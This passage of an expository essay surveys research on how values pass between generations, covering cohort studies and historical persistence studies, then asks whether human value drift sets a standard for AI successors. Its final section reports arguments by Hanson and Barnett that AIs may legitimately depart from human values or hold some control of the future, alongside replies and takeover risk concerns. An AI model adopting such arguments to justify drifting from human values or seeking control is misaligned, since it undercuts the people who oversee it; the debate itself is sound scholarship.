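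τ = variance explained by birth cohort alone / variance explained by birth cohort and survey year

If birth cohort explains 8 percent of the differences in people's answers, and cohort and survey year together explain 12 percent, τ is 8 / 12 = 0.67. A value near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change over time explains almost nothing more.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey then asked 802 people in the eight countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest topics in most countries. When a topic was one standard deviation harder to discuss, τ was about 0.15 higher, and this difference varied little between countries. Opinions on hard topics did not change more overall than opinions on easier ones, and most of the 56 questions showed little change of any kind.

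People may hold their views on such topics more deeply, or they may rarely hear what others think and so have less reason to reconsider. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey could not tell these explanations apart. Their ratings of difficulty are also recent, while the opinions go back to 1981, when a topic such as homosexuality may have been much harder to discuss.

For the acceptability of homosexuality in the United States, τ was about 0.67. This seems to conflict with Kranjac and Wagmiller, who attributed 58 percent of a similar change to change within cohorts. The surveys used different questions, and the measures also differ. τ compares how well two models predict individual answers, while Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how much each process contributed to the change in the average. Some change within cohorts may also be attributed to birth cohort by mistake, because surveys reach the oldest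 cohorts only in early years and the youngest only in later ones.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey acknowledge that Raül Tormos, who studied the same subject across rich countries, found substantial change within cohorts. Using their own method, they find that change within cohorts and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones matter about equally in Sweden. Tormos's finding is evidence against Inglehart's claim that adults' values stay stable.

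### When the year matters more than the cohort

Clark, Chick and colleagues (2026), in *Generational Shifts and Gendered Divides*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about replacement. They analysed American Gallup surveys from 2000 to 2024, mainly to see whether men's and women's attitudes were diverging, and found that they generally moved in parallel. Period effects accounted for much of the change, while cohort effects played only a limited role.

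The questions probably explain much of the disagreement with Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, because the answers measure reactions to conditions more than values. Petrova (2026) reports in *The gender gap in politics is not widening* that seven of the ten questions asked how much people worried about problems such as crime, hunger or illegal immigration. The other three asked how satisfied they were with abortion policies, gun laws and the acceptance of gay and transgender people. A woman may worry less about crime because there is less of it, even if she values safety as much as before. A supporter and an opponent of legal abortion can both become less satisfied with the law.

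Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey found a similar pattern in answers to their questions about institutions. Argentines' confidence in the courts, for example, changed within cohorts around the time of the trials of the former military dictatorship.

But period effects can also dominate on moral questions. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds only minimal differences between American generations and larger ones between survey years. Support for legal abortion fell under Reagan in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s, fell again in the early 2000s and then rose to its highest point in 2022.

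Older adults take part in such changes too. *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) used 25 American surveys from 1972 to 2004 to test the belief that people become rigid and conservative with age. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) reports that the study covered 46,510 adults, compared those aged 60 and over with those under 40, and found no support for this belief. The survey questions covered women's and Black people's roles, the civil liberties of unpopular groups, and private matters such as divorce and the right to die.

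The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes that while some views became more liberal, both age groups became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. It adds that older people remained more conservative overall because they had started out that way. Unlike the repeated interviews described earlier, these surveys questioned different people each time, so they can't show how many individuals changed.

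### How the choice of model affects the answer

Dividing a trend into cohort replacement and change within cohorts only describes what happened, so researchers can do it without separating the effects of age from those of events. They need to separate those effects to know whether young people will keep their views. Each row of the next table fits Kranjac and Wagmiller's trends for 2002 to 2018 equally well. The numbers are percentage points of acceptance.

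| Effect of each year of age | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of each later birth year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.56 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.86 |

In every row, the age and calendar effects add up to the observed rise of 1.31 points a year within cohorts, and the birth-year effect minus the age effect equals the observed 0.56. But if events stopped moving opinion and the population's mix of ages stayed the same, the average would stop rising in the first row. In the other rows, it would keep rising by 0.56 or 0.86 points a year as younger cohorts replaced older ones.

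Hout leaves age out, so he in effect assumes that the middle row is right. As a check, he tested whether cohorts followed different paths over time, as they should if age matters, and found significant differences for only 25 of his 283 questions. This test can detect age effects that don't follow a straight line, such as a change at retirement, but it would miss a steady effect of ageing, because straight-line trends for year and cohort would fit that effect perfectly.

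Clark and colleagues used a cross-classified random effects model, which treats the effects of survey years and birth years as random departures from a general pattern. The model can detect a jump in worry in a particular year, such as during the 2008 recession. But when opinion rises steadily, the model's assumptions determine how much of the rise it assigns to events and how much to cohorts. Their finding that sudden changes affect everyone is therefore more reliable than their finding that cohorts matter little.

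Van der Brug and Kritzinger doubt another assumption of many models, that ageing affects every generation in the same way. American voters who came of age in the 1950s, for example, already identified strongly with a party, so their attachment had little room to grow as they got older.

An analysis that leaves out one kind of change can also hide another. Kratz (2025) followed Germans' concerns about immigration and found that the gap in concern between more and less educated people widened both from one cohort to the next and as people aged. The widening with age appeared only after he accounted for differences between cohorts.

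### How far values move in a generation

Standard deviations make it easier to compare changes in different opinions. Acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 13.6 percent in 1990 to 58.3 percent in 2018. If opinions follow a bell curve, the cutoff for acceptance was 1.10 standard deviations above the average in 1990 and 0.21 below it in 2018, a shift of 1.31 standard deviations. The next table applies this method to several opinions, using figures from Hout, Keskintürk, and Kranjac and Wagmiller. A generation is 28 years, the average age gap between the parents and students of 1965.

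| Opinion | Change in support | Shift per generation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 17% to 67%, 1987–2018 | 1.3 |
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 13.6% to 58.3%, 1990–2018 | 1.3 |
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 11.8% to 13.6%, 1973–1990 | 0.1 |
| The law should ban interracial marriage | 37% to 16%, early 1970s to early 1990s | −0.9 |
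| Extramarital sex is always wrong | 69% to 84%, 1976–2018 | 0.3 |

These are among the larger American changes, and they partly reflect adults changing their minds. Differences between cohorts in the same year are smaller. On same-sex relations, Hout found a gap of about one standard deviation between people born in 1906 and those born in 1990, or about 0.33 standard deviations per generation, after adjusting for characteristics such as education. With a gap of 0.33, a randomly chosen member of the younger generation would be more accepting than a randomly chosen member of the older one about 59 percent of the time. The gap in acceptance of a close relative marrying a Black partner was similar, at about 0.3 standard deviations per generation.

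Drift between cohorts can also stop. In the early 1990s James Davis, founder of the General Social Survey, predicted in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* that the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones would make Americans more liberal at a slower pace, because people born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than those born before it. He was partly right. Cohorts born after the 1950s hardly differ from people born in 1954 in their views on marijuana, premarital sex or housing discrimination, but they became more accepting of same-sex relations.

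Some opinions barely moved. For each question, Hout measured how far the averages for different years and cohorts typically lay from the overall average. This distance was 0.37 standard deviations for same-sex relations, 0.18 for the median question, and at most 0.13 for abortion, gun regulation and party identification, which were all in the quarter of questions that changed least.

Average party identification can stay stable while the meaning of a party label changes. The correlation between Americans' party and their position on a liberal-conservative scale rose from 0.21 in the 1970s to 0.51 in recent years. A daughter who keeps her parents' party may therefore be joining a group whose members hold quite different views from those its members held when her parents were young.

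Other opinions moved against the general liberal trend or reversed direction. Disapproval of extramarital sex grew while most other sexual attitudes became more permissive. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on the military rose from 11 percent at the end of the Vietnam War to 60 percent in 1980. It fell in the mid-1980s and rose again after the Cold War, even though each new cohort supported military spending slightly less than the one before.

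## Values that last for centuries

Economists have reported in dozens of persistence studies that events and ways of life from centuries ago still affect what people value. But acceptance of same-sex relationships in the United States rose by more than a standard deviation in one generation. If values often changed that fast, we could predict almost nothing about people today from the beliefs of people who lived in the same places in the 14th century.

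These studies compare places or ethnic groups instead of parents and children. Researchers measure a historical cause, such as how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group, and a modern outcome, such as trust. They then estimate:

modern outcome = a + b × historical cause + c × controls + error

The controls are other characteristics, such as climate or income, that might explain the link. The number of interest is b, which researchers often express in standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the cause.

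Controls only help with characteristics that someone has measured. For example, groups whose members already distrusted each other may have sold more captives, and may simply have stayed distrustful. Many researchers therefore use an instrument, which is something that changed the historical cause but has no other connection with the modern outcome. The effect is then:

b = difference in outcome per unit of the instrument / difference in cause per unit of the instrument

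### The slave trade and trust

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade made Africans less trusting. Raids and wars supplied most captives at first, but people later began to kidnap and sell those they knew. In the 1840s a German missionary asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had been enslaved, and almost 20 percent said that relatives or friends had sold them. People who trusted others were therefore at greater risk of being enslaved.

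The researchers combined shipping records from 1400 to 1900 with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 African countries. Participants rated their trust in relatives, neighbours, the local council, their own ethnic group and other groups from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). People whose ancestors' group had lost more members to the slave trade, relative to its land area, reported less trust on all five questions. The effects ranged from −0.10 to −0.16 standard deviations.

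An effect of −0.16 is small for any one person. If one group was more exposed to the slave trade than another by one standard deviation, a randomly chosen member of the more exposed group would be more trusting than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 46 percent of the time. Slave exports accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in trust in neighbours.

The instrument was the distance from each group's historical homeland to the coast, where traders bought captives. For every 100 kilometres inland, the measure of slave exports was 0.14 lower and trust in neighbours was about 0.034 points higher. Dividing 0.034 by −0.14 gives an effect of slave exports on trust of about −0.24, somewhat stronger than the estimate without the instrument.

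This method works only if living near the coast did not affect trust in some other way. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore repeated the comparison in ten Asian countries and in a second sample of Chile and several parts of northern Europe. They found no significant link between distance from the coast and trust in either sample. This makes a general effect of coastal life less likely, but it doesn't rule out something specific to Africa's coast, such as earlier contact with colonial powers. Nunn and Wantchekon also controlled for several signs of colonial influence, including railways and missions, and the results changed little.

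### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed that farming methods shaped ideas about the roles of men and women. A plough takes a lot of upper-body strength, and it is hard to look after a small child while driving an animal. Where people used ploughs, men therefore did most of the fieldwork and women worked at home. Where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks, women did more of the fieldwork. Boserup thought that people came to see these arrangements as natural and kept this view after they stopped farming.

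Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this worldwide in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They used records of which ethnic groups traditionally farmed with a plough to estimate the share of each country's population descended from those groups. The table shows how much lower three outcomes were in countries where that share was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points | Difference in standard deviations |
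|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | −5.9 | −0.38 |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | −7.2 | −0.48 |
| Seats in parliament held by women | −2.3 | −0.25 |

Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used the land's suitability for different cereals as instruments for plough use. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, but the two groups of crops are otherwise similar. The results agreed with the main estimates.

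The link between a plough tradition and women's employment vanished when Alesina and colleagues compared districts of the same country, but people in districts with a plough tradition were still more likely to say that men have more right to scarce jobs and make better political leaders. The researchers suggest that the employment link vanished because a person's district is a poor guide to their ancestry. They found the link again in census data that recorded each person's own ethnic group.

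Even if ancestral plough use does affect women's employment today, that employment can still change quickly. It is estimated to be about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in one where nobody does. In the United States, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose by 21 percentage points between 1950 and 1970 alone.

### Pogroms, free cities and the Church

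The longest of the well-known cases covers almost six centuries. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns accused Jews of causing the plague and murdered them. In 2012 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that, among towns with medieval Jewish communities, those that had these pogroms were several times more likely to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s. The Nazi Party also won more votes in those towns, and residents wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

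Voigtländer and Voth used no instrumental variable, and they treated the pogroms as a sign of medieval antisemitism rather than its cause. Their results are therefore evidence that local differences in antisemitism lasted, but not that the pogroms created them. The link between the pogroms and later antisemitism was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that northern Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages now have more civic organisations than other northern cities, and their students cheat less in exams. One of their instruments for independence was whether a city had a bishop in the year 1000, which made independence more likely. In the south, where Norman kings prevented cities from becoming independent, similar cities are no more civic-minded than their neighbours, which supports the idea that independence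 itself mattered. In a 2008 working paper, Guiso and his co-authors estimated that the lack of free cities in the south explains at least half of the north-south gap in civic behaviour.

In 2019 Jonathan Schulz and colleagues linked individualism to the medieval Western Church, which banned marriage between cousins and other relatives. They argued that these bans broke up clans and extended families, so people relied less on kin and more on strangers. Populations that had spent more centuries under the Western Church scored as more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers on many of 20 psychological measures. The pattern appeared between countries and between European regions. But the Church did not spread at random, and regions that came under it early differed from others in many ways.

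### Immigrants' children

A country's history can affect people today through its laws, schools and job market as well as through inherited values. To separate these effects, researchers study the children of immigrants, who grow up in the same country but whose parents come from different ones. If these children differ from each other in the same way as people in their parents' home countries do, the current institutions of those countries can't be the direct cause.

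Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used this method to study women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 US census who were born in the United States to immigrant parents. They used women's employment and birth rates in the ancestral country in 1950 to predict how much these women worked and how many children they had. A one-standard-deviation increase in women's employment in the ancestral country was associated with about 7.5 percent more hours of work, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the birth rate was associated with about 14 percent more children. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for education and the husband's characteristics.

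Alesina and colleagues found a similar pattern for the plough. Among immigrants' children in Europe and the United States, those whose ancestors farmed with ploughs held less egalitarian views on gender, and the women among them were less likely to work.

Nunn and Wantchekon used a related method within Africa. In their survey, 45 percent of people lived outside their ancestors' homeland, so someone whose ancestors' group had lost many people might live in an area that had lost few, or the reverse. The table shows how trust varies with the group's losses and with the area's losses, each with the other held constant.

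| Trust in | Exposure of a person's ancestors | Exposure of the place where they live |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Neighbours | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Local council | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Own ethnic group | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Other ethnic groups | −0.09 | −0.05 |

Ancestry mattered two to four times as much as location. This suggests that people carried most of the mistrust with them and a smaller part came from local conditions, such as weak courts or corrupt councils. But the result applies only to people who live away from their ancestral area, and they may differ from those who stayed.

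Migrants are also not typical of the countries they leave. If cautious families emigrate from one country and adventurous ones from another, their children will differ for reasons unrelated to the values of the two countries. Immigrants' children also often grow up among people of the same origin, so the method separates the effect of inherited culture from that of national institutions, but not the influence of parents from that of the ethnic community.

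### Stable climates and tradition

Some groups seem to hold on to their traditions longer than others. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who also worked on the plough study, tested an explanation from evolutionary anthropology. Grandparents' customs probably still work if conditions stay the same for generations, so it makes sense to follow them, but they are a worse guide if conditions keep changing.

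"Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change" (2021) measured how much the climate in each ethnic group's homeland varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with a more stable climate now consider tradition more important, and their groups have kept more of their customs. Among immigrants' descendants in the United States, for example, those whose ancestors came from places with a more stable climate were more likely to marry within their group and speak its language at home.

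If this is right, no single rate of decay applies to all values or societies. It would also mean that modern societies, where technology and work change within a lifetime, may keep their traditions less well than the societies in these studies did.

### Neighbouring places are not independent

Persistence studies face a statistical problem because places close to each other tend to be alike. Two neighbouring Italian towns share a climate, a dialect and much of their history, so the second adds little to what researchers learned from the first. If researchers treat the two as independent, they will overestimate the precision of their results. Broad regional patterns make the problem worse, because any two variables that both rise from southern to northern Italy will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

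The economist Morgan Kelly raised this criticism in 2019. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, he invented pairs of unrelated variables in which nearby points had similar values. When he used one to predict the other, the results often looked highly significant. In *Understanding Persistence*, he then added three simple checks for regional trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

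Conley and Kelly (2024) simulate 250 towns in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which has the same title as Kelly's first paper. Researchers usually judge significance by the t statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error, and look for a value above 2 or below −2. Unrelated variables would pass this test about 5 percent of the time if the towns were independent, but 38 percent passed when neighbouring towns resembled each other to a realistic degree, and 8 percent had t statistics above 4. In that simulation, the 250 towns contained about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would.

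Large t statistics had been the main defence of persistence studies. A researcher who tries many combinations of variables can usually get a value just above 2, but hardly ever one of 5. According to *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides on Kelly's work, 14 of the 25 studies reported a value above 3.3 and six reported one above 5.1. The simulations show that such values can arise without manipulation or a real effect.

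Some researchers had already tried to deal with the problem. Nunn and Wantchekon used a correction that Timothy Conley had published in 1999, setting it to allow for resemblance between places less than five degrees apart (roughly 550 kilometres at the equator). It barely changed their standard errors. But when Conley and Kelly tested a correction of this type in simulations, it still produced far too many false positives if neighbouring places were very alike.

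Conley and Kelly retested one main result from each of 30 studies. They first added simple controls for region, and 11 results stopped being significant. They then removed regional patterns more thoroughly and estimated the uncertainty of the results by dividing each map into a few large areas, usually four. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. If none of the 30 effects were real, chance would produce about 1.5 significant results at the 5 percent level and 3 at the 10 percent level, so a total of four is hardly better than chance.

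This does not show that the effects are zero. With only four large areas, an estimate has to be more than three times its standard error to be significant, so the test will miss many modest effects. In their 2025 paper in the *Journal of International Economics*, Conley and Kelly say that the available data can't settle whether the past matters a great deal or hardly at all. They also tested only one result per study and ignored other evidence, such as Nunn and Wantchekon's comparison with Asia.

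In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one area. A general law of human behaviour should hold more widely than that, although estimates for small areas are often imprecise.

Studying immigrants' children doesn't avoid the problem. A survey may include thousands of them, but their parents come from a limited number of countries, and neighbouring countries such as Sweden and Norway are still not independent cases when the children live in Chicago.

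### How large are the effects?

The Forethought Foundation, which supported research on the long-term future, hired a researcher to review seven persistence papers, including those on trust, the plough, pogroms, Italian cities and the Church. The reviewer expected them to be wrong, but concluded that some small effects are probably real. In these, a change of one standard deviation in the cause goes with a change of about 0.1 standard deviations in the outcome. The most convincing results came from natural experiments and studies of immigrants' children. The reviewer mostly distrusted the Italian study because its measures of civic behaviour seemed contrived.

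Kelly found that the trust study's result was no longer significant without people from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, where slave raids had been heavy and trust is low. The reviewer at first counted this as a serious weakness, but later corrected that assessment for two reasons. These people are about a quarter of the sample, too many to dismiss as outliers, and leaving out the most affected areas would weaken a real effect as well as a false one. The reviewer became more confident in the study but still could not rule out a coincidence.

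The 0.1 figure seems to conflict with the plough study, where the average effect on the three outcomes was about 0.35. Much of the difference comes from the units. Country averages vary much less than individuals do, so the same gap equals more standard deviations when researchers compare countries. When Alesina and colleagues analysed individuals' views on who has more right to scarce jobs, the effect was about 0.16 standard deviations between countries and 0.09 within them.

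The reviewer also inferred from the effect of 0.1 that at most 10 percent of a deliberate change in values would survive into future generations. This doesn't follow, because the trust study measures the effect of the number of people taken, and nobody knows how much trust fell at the time. If it fell by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of slave exports, an effect of 0.1 today means half of the fall has survived. If it fell by a full standard deviation, only a tenth has.

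Like parent-child correlations, these studies measure only differences, so they would miss any change that Christianity, for example, brought equally to every part of Europe. Northern Italian towns could still be more civic-minded than southern ones even if people in both now have very different values from their medieval ancestors.

### Do such effects need parents?

Nunn and Wantchekon write that parents passed mistrust on to their children, but no persistence study has followed a value from parent to child over the whole period it covers. Family resemblance fades quickly over generations, so parents alone might not be able to preserve a difference between groups for centuries.

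The table shows how much of an original gap between two groups would remain if children took part of a value from their parents and otherwise moved towards the national average. At 28 years per generation, four generations is roughly the time from the end of the slave trade to the 2005 survey, and 21 is the time from the Black Death to the late 1920s.

| Share of the gap kept in each generation | Left after 4 generations | Left after 21 generations |
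|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 6% | Almost nothing |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 11% |

Even the transmission slope for churchgoing, one of the higher ones, is only about one half. At that rate no trace of a medieval difference would have reached the 1920s. The calculation changes if children also learn from other members of their own group:

share of the gap kept = share from parents + share from the rest of the group

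If children take 0.3 of their values from their parents and 0.6 from other people in the same town or ethnic group, the total is 0.9, and 11 percent of the gap remains after 21 generations. If the two shares add up to 1, the gap never closes, even if parents have little influence.

Several findings suggest that people also learn values from the rest of their group. In Fernández and Fogli's study, the ancestral country's influence was stronger in ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. Antisemitism persisted less in German towns with more trade and immigration, as one would expect if residents learned from those around them. Anyone alive in the 1920s also had about two million places (2²¹) in their family tree 21 generations earlier. Many ancestors would fill several of those places, but they would rarely all come from one town. A town could therefore keep its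 antisemitism for six centuries only if newcomers or their children adopted it.

The evidence from Africa allows a larger role for families. People who had left their ancestors' homeland tended to live among fewer members of their own ethnic group, yet their ancestors' history still predicted their trust better than the history of the place where they lived. Parents are an obvious explanation, though other relatives and friends of the same origin could also have taught them mistrust.

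Mistrust could also persist with little teaching. People who expect to be cheated may put up with weak courts, which make cheating easier and give the next generation reason to mistrust others. In theory, slavers could also have captured more of the trusting people, and those who remained could have passed on genes for mistrust. Nunn and Wantchekon acknowledge that they can't tell these mechanisms apart.

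The mistrust caused by the slave trade may also still be fading. Nunn and Wantchekon cite a study by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, which found that East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans did after 45 years of separation, and estimated that the gap would take 20 to 40 years to close. The slave trade lasted more than 400 years and ended only about a century before the survey. If the mistrust is still fading, parents could have passed on some of it over four generations, even though parents alone could not have kept a German town antisemitic for six centuries.

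## Whether human succession sets a standard for AI successors

Human parents have never passed on their values intact, and some writers conclude that people should not demand that artificial intelligence (AI) inherit human values intact either. The economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has argued this at length in response to people who fear that AI systems will become more capable than humans, take control of the future and pursue goals that humans would find worthless or horrifying.

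### Hanson's argument

Hanson first argues that AIs will "literally" be our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines people's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than in DNA. Developers now give AIs human traits such as friendship, laughter and respect for law, because AIs have to work among humans. AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass these traits on. Hanson also concludes that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, however strange those descendants are.

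He then argues in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have consistently adopted new priorities and norms, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually won most conflicts with those ancestors. He expects AIs to do the same, and thinks people could prevent it only with unprecedented power over their descendants.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, criticizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his summary, they argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances, and that a powerful AI would kill us to achieve most of the things it could want. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones.

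People have given Hanson two reasons to treat AI successors differently from human ones. The first is that AIs may change faster. Hanson replies that human culture also changes fast, and that he sees no reason to measure time in years rather than in the events that the creatures experience. The second is that human desires are harder to reshape. He replies that culture makes humans quite pliable too.

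Hanson thinks drift can do harm. In a reply quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he agrees that people would lose things they value about their culture if a very different one replaced it. He fears tight control more, because he thinks a civilisation that stopped its descendants from changing would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. In an interview that Faggella presents in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson judges successors by whether they can adapt.

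On moral grounds, Barnett would grant AIs some control of the future, just as he would human children who don't share his exact values (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). He considers it largely arbitrary to favour human values over those of AIs.

### Replies to Hanson

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) disputes the claim that AIs are our descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that help their own descendants, and most people will have no particular tie to the AIs that a few companies build. Children also resemble their parents partly because of genes, which AIs don't inherit. In any case, what natural selection favours doesn't settle what people have reason to want.

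The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the most detailed reply to Hanson, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He divides Hanson's case into the claim that AIs will be more like us than people fear and the claim that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He thinks Hanson doesn't support the first claim well enough. An AI could do a human job well without human values, and laws that stop people from killing each other may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power.

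Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance, so perhaps we shouldn't fix our descendants' values either. But he points out that almost anyone would be glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented their creation.

He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that our values differ from theirs. Aristotle might be, if someone could convince him that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning has done much to change values. If Hanson is right, and the Greeks would still reject our values after full reflection, then the drift was a loss by their standards. Accepting similar drift in our successors would mean accepting a loss by ours. Past drift that was never endorsed by the people whose values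 were lost is therefore a reason to worry about future humans as well as AIs.

Surveys show that people sometimes accept a change that they live through, though they can't show what Aristotle would have endorsed. For example, more than half of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relationships came from change within cohorts, which means that many people changed their minds. But changing one's mind along with everyone else is a weaker form of endorsement than accepting a change after careful thought.

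Carlsmith accepts that his reply points towards more control over the future, and this makes him uneasy. He adds that such control can still let today's opinions change in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

### How deep does the drift go?

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases two conversations in which Hanson defended his view. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that the values people hold as a means to something else (instrumental values) change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness change little. She also thought that biology limits what humans can value, whereas an AI could value anything.

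Hanson answered that people don't know which of their goals are fundamental. They can't tell whether they want profits so that they will be liked, or want to be liked so that they will make profits. He also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. Someone who loves a song may not mind if it disappears as long as hip hop survives. They may then accept the end of hip hop if music survives, and the end of music if people still enjoy something equally complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

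The evidence can't settle which level of generality Hanson should use to describe values, but it shows that the amount of drift depends on that level. American attitudes to same-sex relationships changed greatly within a generation, while people in most countries still rank the ten basic values in much the same order. Hanson's examples of change include less worship of the old gods, less respect for elders and more self-indulgence. These concern tradition, conformity and pleasure, so drift isn't confined to narrow opinions. But none of them suggests that people have stopped caring about those close to them, the value that people in most countries rank first.

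The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would recover from the initial shock and see much good in today's world. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributed this to how biological humans work, so he would not have similar confidence in AIs. The two men agreed that most people would at first be repelled by the world of a billion years from now.

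Whether AIs will share such a core depends partly on how well training predicts what a mind will want. Hanson thinks it probably predicts something. In the comments on his essay, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave humans crude detectors for nutritious food and ice cream triggers them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Developers might therefore foresee that an AI's goals will go wrong somewhere, but not where.

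### Four possible standards

"As well as humans do" could mean at least four things, and human succession does not meet all of them.

| Standard | Human record |
|---|---|
| Each successor resembles its own parents | Mostly not met. The correlation is about 0.6 for party among American teenagers and about 0.3 for prejudice |
| The population's average stays the same | Met for some attitudes only. American acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 14% to 58% in 28 years |
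| The average drifts no faster than a set limit | Met if the limit is loose. On some fast-moving American issues, cohorts a generation apart differ by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Successors keep what nearly all humans share | Probably met. Countries' rankings of the ten basic values correlate at 0.92 on average |

Resemblance to parents is the hardest standard to apply to AIs. Researchers measure it by correlating parents' values with their children's across many families, which they couldn't do if a single model took over from everyone. The distance between the model's values and those of humans in general would matter instead.

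A limit on drift requires a choice between generations and years. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months. In the 28 years of one human generation, there would be 56 generations of models. If each differed from the one before by 0.33 standard deviations, the human figure, then after 28 years:

- drift in random directions = 0.33 × √56 = 2.5 standard deviations
- drift always in the same direction = 0.33 × 56 = 18 standard deviations

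Each model could move only about 0.006 standard deviations in one direction without exceeding the human rate of change per year. Hanson would prefer to count events rather than years, but years matter to the people who have to notice a change and respond to it, because elections, court cases and schooling proceed at a human pace.

The evidence that humans keep a shared core is only indirect, since it comes from recent surveys.

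### "Children differ from their parents, so AIs may differ from us"

This inference depends on how much children differ, and in what. If parents and children have the same average and spread, the typical difference between them, in standard deviations, is:

typical difference = √(2 × (1 − correlation))

When the correlation between parents' and children's answers is 0.3, the root-mean-square difference between them is 1.18 standard deviations. For two strangers, whose correlation is zero, it is 1.41. So on many questions, a child differs from a parent almost as much as a stranger does. Parents who accept this difference are accepting roughly the variety that already exists among humans.

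An AI's values could lie far outside the human range. If its concern for others were five standard deviations below the human average, it would typically differ from a person by √(1 + 5²) = 5.1 standard deviations, more than four times as much as a child differs from a parent. Weak correlations between parents' and children's values are no reason to accept a difference that large.

The correlations also miss values that nearly everyone shares, because they measure only how people differ from the average. Suppose everyone had a personal AI whose political views correlated with its owner's at 0.9, but all of these AIs were indifferent to cruelty. They would resemble their owners in politics more closely than children resemble their parents, but they would lack the concern about cruelty that nearly every human family keeps from one generation to the next, so the inference fails for such shared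 values.

The comparison with human succession still has some force against the view that an AI's values must match ours exactly. Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", so that losing a single part of it could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, a civilisation might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* traces this to a problem called extremal Goodhart. Two slightly different goals may lead to the same actions in everyday life, but a very powerful agent can search through far more possibilities, and the best option for one goal may be worthless for the other. Scott Alexander gives the example of moral systems that all favour charity and forbid theft. Taken to extremes, one would require filling the universe with rats on heroin, while another would require everyone to sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

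Carlsmith points out that, under this argument, even a very small difference could be dangerous. Most other humans would therefore be dangerous too. Some of his friends would accept a life of simulated bliss, which Yudkowsky lists among the futures that have lost their value. Taken far enough, the argument would give each person reason to distrust even their own future self, who might change slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't go this far.

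Human children could never pass a test that required them to match their parents' values exactly. Even identical twins' political attitudes correlated at only about 0.5 on average, partly because of measurement error. People who demand an exact match from AIs must either distrust their own children equally or explain why AIs should meet a stricter standard.

One could argue that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this an undefended empirical claim. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. Carlsmith also credits her with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are all rather special ones.

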